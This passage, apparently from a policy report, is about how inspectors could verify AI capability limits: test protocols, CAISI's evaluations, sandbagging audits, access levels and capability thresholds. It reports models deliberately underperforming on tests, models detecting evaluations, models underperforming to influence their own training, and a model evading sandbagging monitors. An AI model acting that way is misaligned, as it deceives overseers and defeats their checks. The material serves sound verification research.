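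A small team with GLM-5.2's weights probably could not have achieved this improvement, because it would lack Z.ai's training data, engineers and chips. A government could have comparable resources. The parties would have to agree in advance on how much further training the definition of "elicitation gap" includes, because that determines whether the improvement counts as part of GLM-5.2's gap or as a new ability.

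### American tests of Chinese models

CAISI's evaluations of Chinese models are the closest existing practice to one state testing another's AI. CAISI started in 2025 with several DeepSeek models, which it found lagged behind American ones in performance, cost and security. It then tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, which did worse on hacking and software tasks than American models, including older ones such as GPT-5 and Opus 4. The gap between the two countries' models looked narrower on some measures in 2026.

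| Model | Results published | Main finding |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1 May 2026 | About eight months behind the American frontier, and similar to GPT-5 |
| GLM-5.2 | 8 July 2026 | Similar overall to GPT-5.2 (December 2025), and in hacking to Opus 4.6 (February 2026) |
| Kimi K3, tested with UK AISI | 23 July 2026 | Better at hacking than GLM-5.2, but far below the best American models |

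For the first two models in the table, CAISI ran the published weights on servers it rented. It used the developers' recommended settings, maximum reasoning effort and the same standard agent software for all models. It also reproduced some of the developers' results to rule out a faulty installation. It ran GLM-5.2 in a compressed 8-bit version because that seems to be what Z.ai offers to users.

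CAISI then combines the tests into a single rating with a method from educational testing, in which each model i has an ability θᵢ and each task j a difficulty δⱼ:

P(model i solves task j) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ))

CAISI fits these values to the results and reports abilities on a scale where every 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. DeepSeek V4 Pro is rated 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is rated 1,260. The 460-point difference multiplies the odds by about 14, so GPT-5.5 should solve about 93 percent of the tasks that DeepSeek V4 Pro has an even chance of solving. CAISI gives both ratings a margin of 28 points either way, which comes from the statistical fit and does not account for the possibility that a better setup would have raised the scores.

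The developers rated their models more highly than CAISI did. V4 Pro matched two-month-old American models in DeepSeek's own figures, but CAISI found that it matched an eight-month-old one. Z.ai described GLM-5.2's coding ability as between that of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but CAISI found that it scored well below Opus 4.6 on software engineering tasks that had not leaked.

CAISI has a good argument for its figures, because it chose its tests before seeing the results and included some that are not public. A developer can pick the tests that suit its model, and public questions may have got into the training data. But poor elicitation could also explain part of the difference. The results that CAISI reproduced came from question-and-answer tests in science and mathematics, which shows that the models were running properly but not that the standard agent software suited them. Some of the largest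 differences were on agent tasks.

CAISI used the same budgets and agent software for every model so that it could compare them fairly. An inspectorate would instead need to know the most that each model can do. Using the same setup for all of them could underestimate every model's ability, and it might underestimate a model more than its rivals if its developer trained it to work with different software.

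Refusals also lower scores. For the capability tests, CAISI switched off the filters around the American models but left in place the refusals that developers had trained into all the models. It did not test versions with those refusals removed, though anyone who has the weights can try to remove them. Leaving them in probably made little difference on ExploitBench, since GLM-5.2 never refused in a separate check on ten of the benchmark's tasks. It could matter more in biology, where models decline to answer more often.

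Jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around refusals, don't fully solve this. In CAISI's tests of safeguards, they often reduced the amount of relevant detail in GLM-5.2's answers. An inspector who used one might get an answer that shows less than the model can do.

The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) warned in a November report on Chinese models that their behaviour and security can differ in ways ordinary evaluations may miss. This is a reason to look for more than a high score, though better elicitation might not reveal a behaviour nobody thought to test for.

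Above all, CAISI could usually download the weights. The two institutes jointly tested Kimi K3 without them, before Moonshot was due to publish them. Because of how the model was hosted, they ran only a selection of their tests. Their overall estimate of the model's hacking ability came from ExploitBench alone and had a wider margin of error than those for other models. UK AISI planned to run its usual tests, which range from narrow hacking skills to full network attacks, once the weights were public.

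The published comparison was also hard for outsiders to check. Kimi K3 scored 32.2 percent, against an average of 76.2 percent for leading American models, but the institutes did not name those models, as Shen (2026) pointed out in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*. Treaty inspectors could not count on public weights, so they would need the enclaves or sealed rooms described in the previous section to get the access that CAISI gets by downloading a model, including the freedom to fine-tune it.

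### A sample protocol

Suppose an agreement flags any model that completes a simulated network attack, similar to The Last Ones, in at least half of its attempts. An inspectorate could test a model with 400 billion weights as follows:

1. Agree on the budget before the test starts: 100 million tokens per attempt, ten attempts per setup and three weeks in total.
2. Install the model with the host's recommended settings at maximum effort. Reproduce some of the host's own results, including at least one on an agent task.
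3. Measure a baseline with standard agent software.
4. Repeat the test with the host's own agent software, prompts and tools.
5. Give three teams a week to do better. They work separately, develop their setups on practice networks, and then run the best one on networks they have not seen.
6. Fine-tune the model on practice tasks, using at most 10²¹ operations, and test it again with the best team's setup.
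7. Repeat the highest-scoring test on fresh networks, and report the whole range of results.

This work needs only a modest amount of computing. Generating or reading a token takes this model about 8 × 10¹¹ operations, so an attempt that uses all its tokens takes up to 8 × 10¹⁹, or about 56 hours on one H100 at the chip speed in the earlier examples. Seven setups with ten attempts each would keep 64 chips busy for about two and a half days, although chips often run less efficiently when generating text than when training. Fine-tuning with 10²¹ operations would cover about 420 million tokens and take the same 64 chips around 11 hours. People would spend most of the three weeks trying out ideas.

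If a team tries 50 setups on the same network and reports the best result, it has partly selected for luck. The practice networks in step 5 prevent this. CAISI takes the same precaution when it tests how easily attackers can hijack an agent. It uses one set of scenarios to pick the strongest of 31 known attacks and another to measure that attack's success. Step 7 applies the same separation to the final result.

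The teams work separately so that one team's wrong assumption does not limit all three. Including the host's software lets the inspectors benefit from what the host's engineers have learned about their own model, but this step depends most on the host's honesty. The fine-tuning is mainly meant to remove refusals and accustom the model to this kind of task. Davidson and colleagues gave 1 percent of training computation as typical, which for this model would be 3.6 × 10²³ operations. The inspectors' fine-tuning uses far less, so a determined government could go much further.

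Here is an invented set of results:

| Setup | Completed attacks | Average step reached, out of 32 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard agent software | 1 of 10 | 16 |
| Host's own software | 3 of 10 | 21 |
| Team A | 2 of 10 | 19 |
| Team B | 5 of 10 | 25 |
| Team C | 3 of 10 | 22 |
| Team B's setup with fine-tuning | 7 of 10 | 28 |
| The same, on fresh networks | 6 of 10 | 27 |

The full protocol flags this model, which the baseline alone would have cleared. The inspectors would report that it completed between 10 and 70 percent of attacks depending on the setup, and 60 percent when they repeated the best setup. Because the repeat had only ten attempts, the true rate for that setup could be anywhere from about 26 to 88 percent. The parties would need more attempts to narrow that range.

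The spread between the teams' results also helps indicate whether the model can do more. Team B did much better than the others, and fine-tuning then helped again, so a fourth team or another week might well have found more. If all three teams had succeeded three times out of ten, they might have been near the model's limit, or they might have read the same papers and tried the same methods.

Inspectors could learn more by varying the token budget. Suppose the average step the model reaches rises from 9 to 18 to 27 as the limit goes from 1 million to 10 million to 100 million tokens. The model is still improving at the largest budget, so a user with a larger one would probably get further. If it instead reaches step 26 with 10 million tokens and step 27 with 100 million, extra tokens are unlikely to help much unless someone finds a better way to use them.

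This protocol measures what the model does by itself, but a hacker or a weapons programme would combine the model with human skill. NIST, CAISI's parent agency, is accepting comments until February 2027 on draft guidance for evaluating "uplift", or how much better people do at a task with a model's help. An inspectorate could add an uplift trial, but recruiting and timing human participants would take much longer than running an automated test.

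### Why a cleared model may not stay below the threshold

A low score is only a lower bound on a model's ability, because an untried setup might do better. If a model fails 300 times in a row, inspectors can be 95 percent confident that its success rate in that setup is below about 1 percent, but a new prompting method could still raise the rate to 50 percent. Luck and leaked questions can also push a score up.

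The two GLM models show how quickly a result can become outdated. CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 is dated 8 July, and Z.ai released the much stronger GLM-5.3 only 37 days later. If test results expired after six months, as the previous section suggested, the July result would have stood until January 2027. Inspectors would at least have known from its hash that GLM-5.3 was new, but they would have had no such warning if another user had retrained a copy of GLM-5.2 at an undeclared site. Davidson and colleagues likewise argue that enhancements in general are hard to govern because so many people could develop them.

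A cleared model can also improve through better agent software, with no change to its weights. Some of these improvements will appear in published research, which inspectors can read. The host's engineers may find others and keep them private, for ordinary commercial reasons or because a higher score would put the model over the threshold.

Inspectors can narrow the gap by reusing what they learn. When a team finds a better setup for one model, the inspectorate could try it on the models it has already cleared, provided the hosts keep them available. Ten attempts on each of ten older models would take 64 chips less than four days. Any rise in the scores would show how much the original tests had missed. Over time, the inspectorate would build a record of these errors, which the parties could use to decide how large a safety margin to put below the threshold.

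## Deliberate underperformance and the access needed to overcome it

A model's low test score can also result from sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance caused by either the developer or the model itself. The extra attempts and better prompts that help when a low score is unintentional may do nothing against sandbagging.

### Who is holding the score down

If inspectors check that the tested weights match those on the servers, a host state that wants its model to look weak cannot substitute a weaker one for the test. The same weights must do badly on the test and well in daily use, so the model needs a way to distinguish the two. The host can provide one, because it trains the model and controls its inputs in daily use.

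A scheme to make a model deliberately underperform needs engineers, who could disclose it. Scher and Thiergart expect whistleblower programmes and interviews to work well for verifying a wide range of claims, including claims about how a model was developed.

A model may also underperform when nobody has asked it to. In a test before GPT-5's release, the evaluation company Apollo Research found that the model would sandbag to avoid having capabilities removed, because it needed them for a long-term goal. *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* reports that the goals in the system prompt strongly influenced deceptive behaviour.

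A model can underperform even with a good motive. Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026), in *Exploration Hacking*, gave leading models questions about biology and virology and told them only that they were being trained. Most answers were honest, but some models refused or knowingly gave wrong answers to avoid revealing anything dangerous. An inspector measuring dangerous knowledge would get a score that is too low, and the host might not have expected it either.

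There is little evidence so far that released models deliberately underperform, or sandbag, in ordinary testing. Anthropic reported that its monitoring of Mythos 5.1 found no sandbagging, but monitoring may not be able to detect it. Transformer, a news site that covers AI policy, quotes OpenAI's admission that it would probably fail to catch GPT-6 Astra if the model tried to sandbag covertly. Marcus Williams, who works on monitoring at OpenAI, said he was very worried that Astra was already sandbagging on safety-related tasks.

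An honest host has good reason to help inspectors investigate a suspiciously low score, since its own model may be deceiving it, but a dishonest host will say that the model is weak and that further access would endanger trade secrets. The parties would therefore have to settle the inspectors' access in the agreement, before any particular score is in dispute.

### Volkswagen's emissions software

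Regulators have previously dealt with a product that could detect when it was being tested. From 2009, Volkswagen sold diesel cars in the United States with engine software that detected laboratory tests from signs such as steering wheel position, speed and air pressure. The software ran the pollution controls fully during tests but turned them down on the road, where some cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

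Laboratory tests never exposed Volkswagen's cheating on emissions. In 2013, researchers at West Virginia University used portable instruments to measure the emissions of two Volkswagens on ordinary roads. One emitted 15 to 35 times the American limit and the other 5 to 20 times, although both had passed in the laboratory. The researchers published these results in 2014, and Volkswagen blamed technical faults for more than a year. It admitted cheating in September 2015, after regulators refused to approve its 2016 models without an explanation. In 2017 it pleaded guilty to criminal charges in the United States and agreed to pay $4.3 billion in penalties.

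Within days of the admission becoming public, the US Environmental Protection Agency told carmakers it would add tests under conditions drivers might meet in normal use, without saying in advance what the tests were. The European Union brought in road tests with portable equipment from September 2017. A 2018 regulation then gave the European Commission power to test cars already on sale, order recalls and fine manufacturers up to €30,000 per car.

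The lesson for AI is to test models in conditions that look like ordinary use. This is harder than it was for cars, because anyone can rent a Volkswagen and drive it, while inspectors can see a model's ordinary work only if the host keeps records and lets them use them.

Where such records exist, inspectors could take a recorded request, replace the user's question with their own and leave everything else unchanged. If the host uses a signal in ordinary requests to switch on the model's full ability, the recorded request would contain it. Inspectors could also give the model a recorded task again and compare the two results. If the model did the task well the first time but failed it for inspectors, the host would need to explain why.

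### The auditing game

The best test of whether auditors can spot sandbagging is a contest that the UK's AI Security Institute ran with the research organisation FAR.AI and Anthropic, described in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025). A red team of three or four people prepared five models, some of which hid part of their ability, and a blue team of similar size had to identify which ones did.

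The red team made its two sandbagging models by training Llama 3.3 70B to imitate a much weaker model, Llama 3.1 8B, unless a password appeared in the input. The password let the researchers prove that the models still had the ability they were hiding. A model counted as sandbagging if the password raised its score by at least 10 percentage points on at least one task. The three honest models could score no more than 5 points below the originals, but the red team gave two of them odd habits to confuse the auditors.

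The five tasks covered reasoning, programming, advanced science questions, simulated hacking and noughts and crosses. The blue team estimated the probability that each model was sandbagging. An estimate counted as correct if it was at least 90 percent for a sandbagging model or at most 50 percent for an honest one.

| Model | What it really was | Probability without training access | Probability with training access |
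|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagged on many tasks | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagged on hacking only | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Honest, overused double negatives | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Honest, sometimes switched languages | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Honest, a small model padded to look larger | 95% | 95% |

In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours and could not train the models. It classified one of the five models correctly, while tossing a coin for each would have got 2.5 right on average. It suspected all three honest models, and the only model it recommended for release, Cedar, was one of the two that were deliberately underperforming.

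Most of the blue team's mistakes came from black-box methods, which use only a model's inputs and outputs. Cedar's wrong answers looked like those of a weak model because the red team had trained it on a weak model's answers. The honest models looked more suspicious. An automated reader accused Baobab of sandbagging because its arithmetic was nonsensical and its score of 49.9 percent seemed too close to half to be natural. Yew was Llama 3.1 8B with extra layers that did nothing, but the auditors expected more from a model of its apparent size.

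The blue team also tried sixteen system prompts, including Bible verses, hoping that a sandbagging model would improve more than an honest one. Some honest models improved more than Cedar did.

Methods that look inside the model did better. The blue team trained probes, simple classifiers that read a model's activations (the numbers it computes internally while it works), to estimate whether the model was being deceptive. The probes gave clearly higher scores for Cedar on many tasks, but double negatives also raised their scores, and the probes for Oak did not work at all. The blue team did not trust the correct warning about Cedar enough to use it.

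In the second phase, the blue team had another 80 person-hours and could train the models. For each task, it trained the suspect model repeatedly on one transcript of a stronger model solving a problem correctly, then reran the test. Cedar's score rose above the level that the password unlocked, and the gain on each task roughly matched how much Cedar had been underperforming. The blue team was now right about two of the five models, Cedar and Maple.

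It ran out of time before it could train any model on the hacking task, the only task on which Oak sandbagged. When the researchers did this training after the game, Oak's score rose by 35 points, which they believe would have been enough to catch Oak. Training on a single correct demonstration restored the full performance of every sandbagging model in the study, as long as the demonstration came from the task the model was underperforming on.

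Cedar hid its ability broadly, so a demonstration from the science questions also raised its hacking score by 17 points. Oak hid only one skill, and demonstrations from other tasks barely changed its score on that skill. Inspectors would therefore need at least one demonstration for each capability that the agreement limits. Training the two models not to refuse harmful requests did not restore their hidden abilities and lowered their scores on most tasks.

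Honest models sometimes improved too. A single demonstration raised Baobab's score on the science questions by 10 points, and the blue team continued to believe, wrongly, that it was sandbagging. The reference model, which the auditors knew to be honest, gained 10 points on some of the reasoning tasks.

All of this evidence comes from models that were built to sandbag. Taylor and colleagues warn that a password-locked model may be easier to restore than one that underperforms for reasons of its own, since the latter might adapt to the auditors' methods. But such a model might also have to reason about when to hold back, which the red team's models did not need to do, and that reasoning could reveal the sandbagging. The study also had only one blue team, both sandbagging models in the final game came from the same original model, and the tasks all had clear right answers. It shows that a competent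 team can be fooled but does not establish how often this would happen.

### Whether the false alarms matter

The blue team failed because it had to decide which models were sandbagging. To verify an agreement that limits capability, verifiers need the score a model reaches without sandbagging, but they don't need to know whether it was sandbagging before.

Suppose the parties flag any model that completes half of a set of simulated attacks. One model scores 15 percent at first and 65 percent after training on a demonstration. Another scores 45 percent at first and 55 percent afterwards. Inspectors flag both because both are above the threshold after a small amount of training. They don't have to determine whether either model was holding back, which would be very hard to judge for the second. Taylor and colleagues similarly suggest that developers put robust elicitation first, because detecting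 underperformance requires avoiding two kinds of error, while elicitation only has to make sure that no model is left underperforming.

Intent would still matter in deciding the consequences. American law bans devices that defeat emissions tests, separately from its limits on the emissions themselves, and an AI agreement could likewise ban deliberate concealment. To prove a breach of that rule, inspectors would need evidence such as training data, internal messages or staff testimony, because a jump in the score would not prove that the concealment was deliberate.

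A more awkward objection is that the training may add ability as well as reveal it. A host could fairly complain if inspectors taught its model to hack and then flagged it for hacking. The figures for Oak give this complaint some support. Its score rose by 35 points, but the password unlocked only 13. The other 22 points were either new skill or ability that the model had never shown under any conditions, and the experiment cannot separate the two. The problem was worse in noughts and crosses, where most models went to nearly 100 percent after one demonstration because the opponent always played the same way and they could repeat the winning moves.

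Inspectors can easily prevent that kind of false gain by taking the demonstration from one practice network and running the test on others, as in the previous section's protocol.

The rest of the objection depends on how much training the inspectors do. Suppose they train the 400-billion-weight model from the earlier examples 30 times on a demonstration 10,000 tokens long. That takes about 7 × 10¹⁷ operations, or roughly half a minute on 64 H100s. If that puts the model over the threshold, the host could do the same at any time, so it makes little difference whether the ability was hidden or the model was just short of having it. This argument no longer works if the training takes months, because almost any large model might then learn the skill.

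As with the elicitation gap, the parties would have to fix the permitted amount of training in advance, and inspectors would report the scores before and after it. They could also give the same training to a reference model that both sides know. If the reference model gains 10 points and the suspect model gains 50, the host will find it hard to argue that the suspect model's whole gain was new ability taught by the training.

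### When a model resists the training

Inspectors may not have correct demonstrations to train a model on. People may be unable to write them for open-ended work such as research, and should not write them for some weapons tasks. Inspectors could use reinforcement learning instead, but it can only strengthen good attempts that the model makes on its own. If the model never makes one, its score stays flat, as it would if the model lacked the ability.

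Jang and colleagues call this exploration hacking, and they built models that do it. They trained Qwen3-14B, a small open model, to underperform on programming and biology tasks, then tried to recover the ability with reinforcement learning. On one programming benchmark, a model that had only been told to underperform recovered within 100 training steps, but one trained to underperform still scored low after more than 500. In a biology test, another model got worse on questions labeled as evaluations and better on unlabeled ones.

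Training on correct demonstrations worked where reinforcement learning had failed. Ten steps raised the biology model's accuracy from 80 to 98 percent. The programming models recovered after 80 to 100 steps, using demonstrations from a smaller model that the researchers had filtered for quality. Inspectors may therefore not need a stronger model than the one they are testing. Jang and colleagues also found that resistance was harder to sustain on tasks that give partial credit, which favours tests like the 32-step network attack described in the previous section over multiple-choice questions.

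In a less encouraging recent result, Soopal, Agrawal and colleagues (2026) built small models that failed mathematics problems only when the prompt announced an audit (*Stress-Testing Sandbagging Detection Under Adaptive Attack*). They trained one model on 50 correct solutions, without the announcement in the prompts, and its accuracy under audit fell from 4 percent to 1 percent. In the auditing game, by contrast, the demonstrations came from the evaluation itself. It is probably safest to train on examples that match the test in every detail, including any wording the model could use to recognize the test.

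None of these models chose to resist. Jang and colleagues tested whether leading models might by putting 12 of them in a simulated working environment with files explaining that they were in training. The models deliberately underperformed to influence their training in 18 to 23 percent of trials, depending on how much the files revealed. They rarely did so when the information was minimal and came in the system prompt. Many models reasoned about the training but still did the task properly, so at present they seem to lack the inclination to underperform more than the ability.

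### How often models suspect a test

A model that underperforms of its own accord has to suspect that it is being tested. The ability to recognize tests is called evaluation awareness, and it is improving. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) showed 12 models 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked which were which. The models' AUROC scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, with Claude Opus 4.6 the highest. AUROC is the chance that a model rates a random test as more test-like than a random piece of real use, so guessing would score 0.5. Among the models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, the newest from each company did best.

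These models were answering a direct question. Other studies count how often a model raises the matter itself, or shows signs of it internally.

| Model and setting | Sign of suspicion | Share of samples |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, Apollo's tests, maximum effort | Written reasoning | 50.6% |
| GPT-6 Astra, Apollo's tests, very high effort | Written reasoning | 41.1% |
| GPT-5.5, Apollo's tests, very high effort | Written reasoning | 27.7% |
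| GPT-6 Astra, simulated office coding | Written reasoning | 9.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, simulated office coding | Written reasoning | 2.8% |
| Claude Mythos Preview, behaviour tests | Internal activations | About 29% |
| Six open-weight models, honesty tests | Written output | At most 6.1% |

The figures for OpenAI's models are from its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report released with the model in September. The figure for Mythos Preview is from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), as summarised in *Evaluation Awareness*, and the last row is from *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026). The settings differ too much to rank the companies by these figures.

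How often models write that they suspect a test is only a lower limit on how often they suspect one. Li and colleagues note that models without a separate reasoning stage mention tests in fewer than 1 percent of cases, though they do not obviously behave as if unaware. Most models that suspect a test carry on as normal, so suspicion does not necessarily mean sandbagging, but it does make a good result weaker evidence. Apollo had three days with Astra and could see its reasoning on two of them. It said that the low rates of misbehaviour it found were not substantial evidence about the model either way.

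Realistic tests make a model less likely to suspect that it is being tested. For the simulated coding in the table, OpenAI took more than 54,000 tasks that its own staff had given to AI agents and had Astra do the next step of each. When another model had to pick the real record from a pair, it wrongly chose Astra's simulated version 42.6 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected from guessing. Astra suspected a test in about a tenth of these cases, far less often than in Apollo's scenarios, although ordinary coding is also less likely to arouse suspicion.

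If a model cannot reliably recognize tests, holding back whenever an input looks like a test would also make it underperform on some real work, and its users might notice. A host that arranges the sandbagging can avoid this problem by giving the model a completely reliable signal that it is being tested. Realistic tests therefore work better against a model that sandbags on its own than against a state that has planned the sandbagging.

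### Five levels of access

The auditors' results improved as they gained more access to the models. Soopal and colleagues sort detection methods by the access they need: output text, token probabilities, activations or permission to train the model. Adding access to the weights gives five levels that an agreement could grant, and each level includes the more limited ones.

| Access | What it can detect | Main weakness |
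|---|---|---|
| Queries only | Careless sandbagging, such as implausible mistakes | A good imitation of a weaker model |
| Reasoning and token probabilities | A model that writes down its plan to underperform | A model that needs no written plan |
| Internal activations | Signs of deception or of suspecting a test | Harmless habits can look the same |
| Permission to fine-tune | A score that jumps after a correct demonstration | Needs suitable demonstrations |
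| Full weights | All of the above, without the host in between | The host risks losing the model |

If inspectors can only query a model, they might borrow a method psychologists use to test for faked memory loss. On multiple-choice questions with four options, someone who knows nothing gets about 25 percent right. The chance of getting 10 or fewer right out of 100 by guessing is less than one in a thousand, so a person who does that badly probably knows the answers and is avoiding them. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) describes an attempt to apply this method to small language models told to underperform. The models favoured certain positions in the list of options rather than avoiding the right answers, so their scores looked like those of models that didn't know the answers.

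Asking the model whether it is sandbagging is also unreliable. In an experiment described in *Did you lie?* (2026), ordinary Llama models confessed to sandbagging they had not done, the 70-billion-weight version on 3 of 11 questions and the 8-billion version on 6 of 11. Checks on the text of the answers also quickly lose accuracy against an opponent who knows about them. In Soopal and colleagues' experiment, one such check went from nearly perfect to little better than guessing after the test model's developer retrained the model twice.

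Written reasoning has been the most useful evidence for catching models that deliberately underperform. It exposed the models that Jang and colleagues built, because those models discussed their plans openly. But newer models need written reasoning less and control it better. OpenAI measured how often models could follow instructions about the form or content of their own reasoning. For reasoning of about 1,000 tokens, GPT-5.5 succeeded 1.7 percent of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1 percent and GPT-6 Astra 60.9 percent. When OpenAI told Astra to underperform without being noticed, it evaded monitors designed specifically to catch sandbagging.

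Activations are harder to disguise, but a probe's results are also harder to interpret. Soopal and colleagues trained a probe to distinguish a sandbagging model from the original model, and it did so perfectly on new questions. But it also flagged about 99 percent of examples from models fine-tuned for harmless purposes. The probe had learned to detect fine-tuning, which every deployed model has undergone, so an inspector using such a probe would accuse every developer of sandbagging.

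Permission to fine-tune is the lowest level of access that lets inspectors act on a low score instead of just doubting it. Inspectors could fine-tune a model without receiving its weights, as some companies' customers already do through online services. But if the host runs the service, inspectors have to trust that it really carried out the training, and a host that is hiding an ability would be tempted to do it badly. Spot checks like those described earlier for fine-tuning in the cloud could help.

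With the full weights, inspectors can do the training themselves and keep the host from seeing which abilities they are checking. They can also add random noise to the weights. This usually makes a model worse, but it sometimes disrupts whatever is suppressing an ability, so the score goes up. Jang and colleagues saw a clear but temporary rise in their programming model's score. The effect was weak in the auditing game's follow-up tests, where the best score with noise was on average 9 percent above the starting score on tasks where a model was sandbagging and 4 percent above it on other tasks.

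If an agreement sets a capability threshold, inspectors seem to need at least permission to fine-tune the model, and access to its weights in an enclave or a sealed room would be better. With less than fine-tuning access, inspectors can catch a careless cheat, but they can't rule out that a model scored low because it was deliberately underperforming.

### What existing law allows

The European Union probably has the strongest legal power to test a general-purpose model over its developer's objections. Article 92 of the AI Act lets the European Commission evaluate such a model when the documents it has requested are not enough to judge whether the developer is complying, or when it is investigating systemic risks, for example after a warning from the Act's panel of independent scientists. The Commission can appoint outside experts to carry out the evaluation. Under the Act's timetable, these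 powers took effect on 2 August 2026, a year after the developers' own obligations. A developer that denies access can be fined up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The article allows the Commission to request access through a programming interface or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". An ordinary interface gives the first level of access in the table, and sometimes token probabilities. The Commission could argue that the wording also covers activations, fine-tuning or even the weights, but the article names none of them, and a developer could dispute whether they were appropriate. The voluntary code of practice that accompanies the Act goes further on method, because companies that sign it promise evaluations that reduce the risk of sandbagging, but they run most of those evaluations themselves.

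The Act would also miss many of the models that matter most to an arms-control inspector. It applies to models on the EU market and exempts AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. In the United States, CAISI still depends on agreements with companies, as the British institute does in the UK. Apollo had three days of access to Astra by arrangement with OpenAI.

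An international agreement could borrow the EU's basic design, in which the authority decides when to test and fines the developer if it refuses, but it would have to be much more specific about access. If the text promised only "appropriate" means, a host state with something to hide would offer only queries through an interface and call that appropriate. The inspectors would then be in the same position as the blue team in the first phase of the game.

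## Where to set the threshold and who decides

Inspectors with full access to a model still need a rule for which results to flag. The parties could agree on a fixed score, a score set a certain distance below the best current model's, or a limit on one dangerous ability. The choice of rule affects which models are flagged, and therefore which countries and companies are affected.

### Three kinds of threshold

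A fixed score is a number on a scale of general ability. For example, the parties might flag every model that scores 155 or more on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests.

A relative threshold moves with the best model's score. For example, the parties might flag every model that scores within 10 points of the record. In November 2026 the record was 174, so the threshold would have been 164.

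Each dangerous ability, such as helping with biological weapons, cyberattacks or AI research, needs its own test and threshold. AI research is included because a model that speeds it up could help its owner build much more capable models.

A useful test for these rules is a model that is strong overall but weaker in one dangerous field. Moonshot released one in October 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro, a further-trained version of Kimi K3. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* reports gains in every field, including a score just below Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 on a test of coding agents. But AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports that the company had also reduced the model's hacking ability, amid fears that more autonomous AI could make hacking much worse.

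Moonshot says it reduced Kimi K3.1 Pro's hacking skills by removing material about cyberattacks from the training data. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) gives the results of Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws. The released version solved 81 percent of the tasks, compared with 90.5 percent for a version trained with the material and 33.3 percent for the earlier Kimi K3.

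| Rule | Would inspectors flag the version without the cuts? | Would they flag the released version? |
|---|---|---|
| Index score of 155 or more | Probably, since Kimi K3 already scored 157 | Probably |
| Within 10 points of the record | Unclear | Unclear |
| 85% or more on the hacking test | Yes | No |
| 75% or more on the hacking test | Yes | Yes |

A fixed score gives a developer no credit for removing a dangerous skill. A hacking threshold does, but only if it falls between the model's scores before and after the change. The removal reversed only about a sixth of the improvement since Kimi K3, so the released model is still a strong hacker. Maier (2026) points out in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the announcement is a launch post, not a technical report. Anyone with the weights could also try to train the missing skill back in, so inspectors should fine-tune the model themselves before they trust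 the lower score.

A model might score 165 on the index but only 10 percent on a test of biological weapons knowledge. A fixed index threshold of 155 would flag it, but a biology threshold would not. The biology threshold seems fairer, but a model that reasons well in every other science may need only a little training to catch up in biology. The parties could use both rules. The index score would determine which models get the most thorough tests, and the biology score would determine which ones inspectors flag.

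Conversely, a general score may miss a specialist model. GLM-5.2 scored 152 on the index, below the example threshold. Its successor GLM-5.3, built on the same base model, scored 84.5 percent on CyberGym, a test of finding known security flaws, beating Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Both American models score above 160 on the index. Epoch AI, the research group behind the index, later had GLM-5.3 attack recent versions of the Firefox browser in an offline experiment. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that the model broke into six of them without human help, for about $1,000 each. It did not succeed with Chrome.

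A relative threshold has a different weakness, because one company's release can change the status of other models. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November, it raised the record from 169 to 174, so a threshold set 10 points below the record would have risen from 159 to 164. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, which score about 161 and 162, would have gone from flagged to cleared without becoming any less dangerous. Inspectors would also need to know the best score, which a company can hide by not releasing its best model.

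### How the Epoch index works

A single test stops being useful when the best models get nearly everything right, so Epoch AI combines 41 benchmarks, or standard tests, into one scale. A model does not have to be tested on all of them. If models A and B have both been tested on an old benchmark, and B and C on a newer one, B's results connect the two benchmarks and allow a comparison of A with C.

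The method comes from item response theory, which Columbia University's *Item Response Theory* describes as a family of models for estimating a trait that nobody can observe directly, such as knowledge, from people's answers. CAISI's ratings of Chinese models use the same idea. A simple version for whole benchmarks adds a slope a to the model's ability C and the benchmark's difficulty D:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

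Suppose a benchmark has a difficulty of 150 and a slope of 0.1 (invented values). A model with an ability of 150 should score 50 percent, a model at 160 should score 73 percent, and one at 174 should score 92 percent. On a harder benchmark with a difficulty of 175 and the same slope, the models at 160 and 174 should score 18 and 48 percent. The harder benchmark separates these two models better, which is why the index needs new benchmarks as models improve.

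The scale is arbitrary. Epoch sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, as *A four-axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* explains, and every other score follows from these. A score of zero has no special meaning. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* compares the index to IQ and argues that no existing measure of AI ability has the equal steps of a thermometer. A 10-point lead might therefore matter much more at one level than another, which is a problem for a relative threshold.

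A single overall score also hides differences between fields. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives Astra 166 overall, 170 in mathematics and 164 in software engineering. With a limit of 167, inspectors would flag Astra if they tested only mathematics but clear it if they tested only software engineering.

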